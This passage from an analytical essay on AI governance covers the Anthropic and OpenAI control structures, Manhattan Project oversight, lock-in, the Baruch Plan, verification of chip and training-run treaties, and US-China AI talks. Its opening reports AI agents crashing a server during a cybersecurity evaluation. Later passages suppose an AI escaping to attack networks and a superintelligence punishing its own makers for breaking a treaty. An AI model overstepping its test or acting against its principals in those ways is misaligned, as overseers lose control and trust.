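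The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the agents did the damage during testing. The committee could have demanded other precautions only if somebody had told it about the problem.

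The foundation can also give up its control, but it must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or surrenders its sole right to appoint directors. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so the state could have as little as three weeks to find legal grounds to object.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, was meant to gain control of the board in stages, choosing first one of five directors and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board now has seven seats.

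| Seats | Who fills them | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Nobody can outvote the founders |
| 3 | The trust | Nobody |
| 1 "designated" seat | The trust | The board's nominating committee, which can send the choice to an employee vote |

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying a TechCrunch article, describes the rules for the designated seat. The nominating committee can also object if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The founders and the trust therefore have three secure seats each, and the employees may decide who gets the seventh. This is probably why Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders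 do have to agree among themselves, because if they can't form a majority, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so the trust had chosen only three of the six directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties under the rules that applied before the company listed its shares. The trust had the right to control the board, but until it filled the empty seat, Amodei would have won any vote that split its three directors from the other three.

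The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company some say in who supervises it. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The newest trustee, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined five days before the company filed to go public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the structure. The trust's founding agreement isn't public, but loops presumes it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

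Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say it has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, so most of the people it is supposed to help cannot. As far as outsiders know, the trust has never overruled Anthropic's managers on anything important. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have agreed with the managers so far or have chosen not to use their power.

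### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

A government project would be subject to a legislature instead of a board. Congress must approve federal spending, which should have given it a check on the Manhattan Project.

At first the War Department hid the Manhattan Project's money inside larger budgets for army engineering and war production. By early 1944 the sums were too big to hide that way, so in February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told three leaders of the House what the money was for, and in June he told four senators. They agreed to get the funds approved without a debate. The project cost about $2 billion, and most of the other 500 or so members of Congress voted for the funding without knowing that the project existed.

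In 1943, Senator Harry Truman nearly uncovered the atomic bomb project while investigating waste in military spending. He asked about a huge plant in Washington State, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

Workers had little chance to object either, because the army told most of them only what their own jobs required. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, but almost nobody else left. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender, but the petition did not reach him in time.

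The Manhattan Project needed a huge workforce, but this dependence did very little to restrain it. Secrecy can weaken the check that workers provide long before AI replaces any of them. Congress regained some control in 1946, when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission and set up a joint committee to oversee it. This was easy because the bomb had not given the army any power over Congress. A secret AI project might gain such power before most legislators had heard of it.

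### The comparison with the One Ring

One essay compares a single AGI project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its wearer enormous power and corrupts them. The essay deliberately presents only the reasons to fear such a project, though its author accepts that one may be inevitable, or even the best option available.

The essay argues, in part, that a project wrongs everyone else by gaining enough power to take over the world, whatever its intentions. Persuading people or selling them things leaves them free to refuse, whereas such a project suddenly puts every other country and company at its mercy. The essay compares this to slavery, where a person with a kind master is still a slave. An international coalition would be better, but it would still be partly illegitimate without the consent of its citizens, which would be hard to get if AI were advancing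 very quickly.

The essay also offers a reason why power corrupts. People behave well partly because they depend on others who can reward, criticise or abandon them. Someone with overwhelming power no longer feels that pressure, and the prospect of such power attracts people who want it for bad reasons. Having several projects would help, unless they colluded.

The comparison fails at the end of the story, when the Ring is destroyed. Nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to train AI, so a government that refuses to build it may leave it to a less scrupulous one. A treaty that stopped everybody would solve this problem, but its enforcers would need considerable power of their own. The Ring also has a single wearer, while a project can be subject to a board, courts and elections, so that the people involved continue to depend on one another. That is a reasonable reply if they can actually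 stop each other, but the directors who dismissed Altman found that they couldn't. The essay would still favor looking hard for an alternative before starting such a project.

### Power that doesn't wear out

Bad rulers have usually lost power eventually because they died, their successors quarreled, or their soldiers changed sides. AI could remove many of these weaknesses, because it doesn't age, and engineers can copy it exactly and check the copies for errors. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outside force could stop it. This would be lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse.

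A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If AI reduced that annual chance to 0.1%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. Lasting that long would require AI that stays reliably obedient for centuries and a regime with no serious rivals, so not every early lead in AI is likely to produce such a regime. But even a small chance of a 700-year dictatorship is a strong reason to avoid irreversible choices.

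This is why MacAskill wants a joint project to begin with a temporary treaty. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, and they stepped down when their terms ended, normally within six months. In the first century BC, Sulla and then Julius Caesar held the office without that limit. By then many soldiers depended on their general, rather than the state, for land and money. The term limit had worked while the army was loyal to Rome, and AI that was loyal to its operator would weaken a modern time limit in the same way.

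An expiry date is more convincing if the system stops by itself. Buterin's chips, for example, would need new signatures every week, so people who wanted to end the arrangement would only have to stop signing. The holder could still try to build chips without the lock.

Dividing power is meant to ensure that someone can still refuse if those in control try to stay past the end of their term. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) models AI governance on the separation of powers and federalism. It treats AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, states and companies, and proposes checks and balances between all four. It concedes that its proposals presuppose a liberal democracy with a market economy, so this approach has less to offer where no independent courts or legislature exist.

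Others think that any founding choice will entrench itself, even one with an expiry date, because whoever runs the interim project will know more about the technology than anyone else, will have the best AI advisers when the talks reopen, and can arrange things so that delay suits them. The UN Security Council became hard to change even without AI. Its five permanent members got their vetoes in 1945, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect unless all five ratify it. The council gained four more temporary members in 1965, but the vetoes remain.

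Intelsat is a counterexample, since the United States accepted a smaller vote in 1973. But the partners in an AI project might grow weaker during the interim term instead of stronger. They would do better to get their share of the chips, keys and encrypted weights before the project starts, when the project most needs their consent.

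## Whether states can reach and verify an agreement in time

A joint project, a ban and a negotiated balance of power all require rival governments to sign an agreement and check whether the others are keeping to it. Sceptics doubt that great powers would ever do this with a technology that could decide wars. Their usual example is the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

### The Baruch Plan

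In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the deputy head of the State Department, how the world could control atomic energy. Acheson's advisers included David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who supplied many of the technical ideas. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report came out in March.

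The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence. The report rejected the alternative of banning bombs and sending inspectors to watch each country's nuclear plants. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what a government intended. Under the Authority, their job would be much simpler, because any dangerous plant it did not run would break the agreement, whatever the plant's purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would not gain a monopoly.

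President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch loosened the Authority's ownership of the mines and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and work out the controls afterwards. Moscow also refused to give up its veto.

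Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had its own. America's friends would probably also have outvoted the Soviet Union in the Authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its best counter to the huge Soviet army before anyone could check that Stalin had kept his side of the deal. China would face a problem similar to the Soviet Union's if it had to stop its largest training runs while American companies kept their best models.

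On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union had started its first reactor five days before the vote, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 170 in 1949, and by 1986 the world had roughly 70,000.

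### What carries over to AI

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons from this history in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had proposed handing the whole atomic industry to an international body. But the support was fragile and partly cynical, since some officials backed the plan expecting the Soviet Union to refuse it. Secrecy probably did harm, public opinion favoured cooperation but was poorly informed, and scientists had influence only if they understood politics. Zaidi and Dafoe describe policymaking as closer to muddling through than to grand strategy. They expect similar schemes for AI to face many obstacles but don't conclude that such schemes are hopeless.

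The comparison with nuclear weapons is too pessimistic in some respects. American and Chinese AI developers are months apart, so neither country has to surrender a monopoly. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, whereas ten countries have built nuclear weapons.

The comparison with atomic weapons in 1946 is too hopeful in other respects. Governments then knew what an atomic bomb could do, but governments today disagree about what superintelligence could do and whether anyone can build it. The US government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, whereas today's AI developers are private companies whose customers and shareholders would object to a halt. A country could also keep a copy of a model's weights after handing them over, which has no equivalent when a bomb is dismantled.

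Later treaties are more encouraging. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Earlier talks had stalled over how many inspections a year were needed to police underground tests. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three, so the treaty left out underground tests. Governments can evidently agree quickly if they limit a deal to what they can already verify. But American and Soviet inspectors didn't begin visiting each other's missile bases until 1988, and 42 years is probably too long to wait for inspections under an AI agreement.

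### How governments could check

**Counting chips.** Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later confirm that its owner still had it. These checks would expose anyone building a large undeclared stock of new chips, but would miss older chips, smuggled ones and any from a secret factory. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a register would need little new technology, but China would have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

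**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors could start counting chips and measuring power supplies in declared data centres at once, but they can't see what the chips are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, and that developers keep records to prove how they trained the model. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million declared chips for a banned run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. For the same chance of catching a run on 100 chips, inspectors would have to check about 30,000.

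This works only for chips that a country declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium.

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a computer whose location is known. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The software can't locate a chip that its owner keeps offline.

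Meters on power lines and network cables could also show whether thousands of chips are working on one job, but they are less good at showing what the job is. A large part of training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones. From outside, this looks a lot like answering customers' requests.

The owner also has physical possession of the chips and can tamper with them. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys that processors use to prove what they are running. China is also unlikely to accept American monitoring devices that it can't take apart, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20 chip.

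**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Staff can reveal things that measuring devices would miss, including secret sites and the purpose of a training run. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then employed tens of thousands of people in a programme to make them. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Interviews need no new technology, but they need witnesses who can speak without endangering their families. Interviews would also miss a small, loyal team, and teams will get smaller as AI does more of the research.

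**Intelligence.** Satellites can spot large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and spies can intercept messages or recruit insiders. States already do all this without anyone's permission. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but 100 H100s draw only about as much as a hundred American homes. Satellite images also can't show whether a computing job is permitted or banned.

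These methods are more convincing together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices and three rely on people. If each layer independently caught half of all cheats, all six would miss fewer than 2%. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but that some of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined attackers. So human inspectors and spies could support a crude agreement now, but an agreement that depends on checking what each chip is doing needs more research.

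### Why the target keeps shrinking

All these checks work better on large projects, and better algorithms allow smaller projects to achieve the same result. MacAskill's draft treaty limits training runs to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The table shows what a cheat would need to match the result of a run that size if the computing required kept falling by about two-thirds a year. It assumes 100 days of training on H100s that run at 40% of their rated speed and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

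| Years after signing | Computing needed (FLOP) | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 3 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11,000 | 15 megawatts |
| 5 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 7 | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |

Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably find the cluster in the third year but might well miss the one in the seventh. Newer chips do more work than an H100, so the number of chips needed would fall even faster. If AI took over AI research, the seven years could become one or two.

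Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. In 2023, Google DeepMind used its DiLoCo method to train a language model on eight separate groups of chips. The groups exchanged about 500 times less data than usual, so they didn't need to be in one building. Anyone violating an agreement could also skip most of the training by starting from published or stolen weights.

Governments could lower the limit every year, but each cut would bring more harmless users under inspection. They could also restrict research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does, but a better algorithm may fit on a page, and satellites cannot detect it. Verification is therefore more likely to work for several years than for decades, and it will work for longer if it starts earlier.

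### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

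The United States and China describe the agreement slightly differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI.

The two governments also differ on substance. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), which sounds like a complaint about chip controls. Four days later, the ministry's spokesman supported both dialogue with the United States and a central role for the United Nations, in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump rejects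 any such role for the UN. He also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The next round was due in November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

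Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military pledge or a session of the dialogue. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the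 decision to use nuclear weapons. If both presidents made the new pledge, it is broader than the 2024 one but much harder to check.

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Announced by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | Announced by both, without public rules on what to report |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent; absent from China's account |
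| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent; no published result |
| Limits on training, chip registers or inspections | In neither government's announcements |

A hotline is still useful. If an AI escaped and attacked Chinese networks from American servers, an early call might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, though some experts thought working groups and military crisis talks might make the relationship more durable. But a hotline doesn't settle who controls AI, and it tests only whether the two governments can talk. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

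### Controls that pull the other way

Both governments are restricting what the other can get. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy with a licence. According to Asia Times, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s by around the time of the two leaders' Beijing summit in May, but Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing was urging companies to use domestic chips. In November, Bessent still saw few orders.

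Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, and the US government has moved to stop that too. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*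 (2026).

American chip controls could help an agreement by giving Washington something to trade, such as better chips in return for inspections. This works only while China wants the chips, and the controls encourage it to do without them. The controls also push Chinese production into factories that no foreign register covers, which would make chips harder to count later. China's draft might complicate joint testing if a restricted model needed a licence before foreign evaluators could run it on their own machines. But both governments are building up lists, licences and records of who has what, which inspectors would also need.

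### Preparing before there is a deal

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for the ability to slow down is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. A government can pay for tamper-resistant meters and trial inspections without trusting China or deciding where any limit should be. If it waits for a treaty before developing these tools, negotiators may have no way to verify compliance. Building the tools would still not settle who decides when to use them.

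Manheim (2026) suggests an even easier preparation in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*. Governments and companies would publicly agree in advance that anyone who breaks a widely accepted AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would do much of the enforcing. If it shared ordinary human values and knew about the agreement, it could punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. Making the agreement public would help because it would then be hard to keep out of the AI's training data.

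The proposal would add the punishment that deterrence by sabotage lacks. Suppose a country that cheats gains 100 if its AI obeys and loses 200 if the AI sides with everyone else. The country should not cheat if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in three.

A government planning to cheat would try to train an AI that obeys only it, so it might put the chance of being punished near zero. Manheim replies that an AI indifferent to broken promises would be too untrustworthy for its makers to want, and hopes that most would not build one. But a government confident in its engineers might want an AI that obedient. The proposal also asks an AI to judge which treaty violations deserve punishment, and many governments would be reluctant to give it that power. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at the margin. It would also need rules to enforce, which the United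 States and China have not begun to write.
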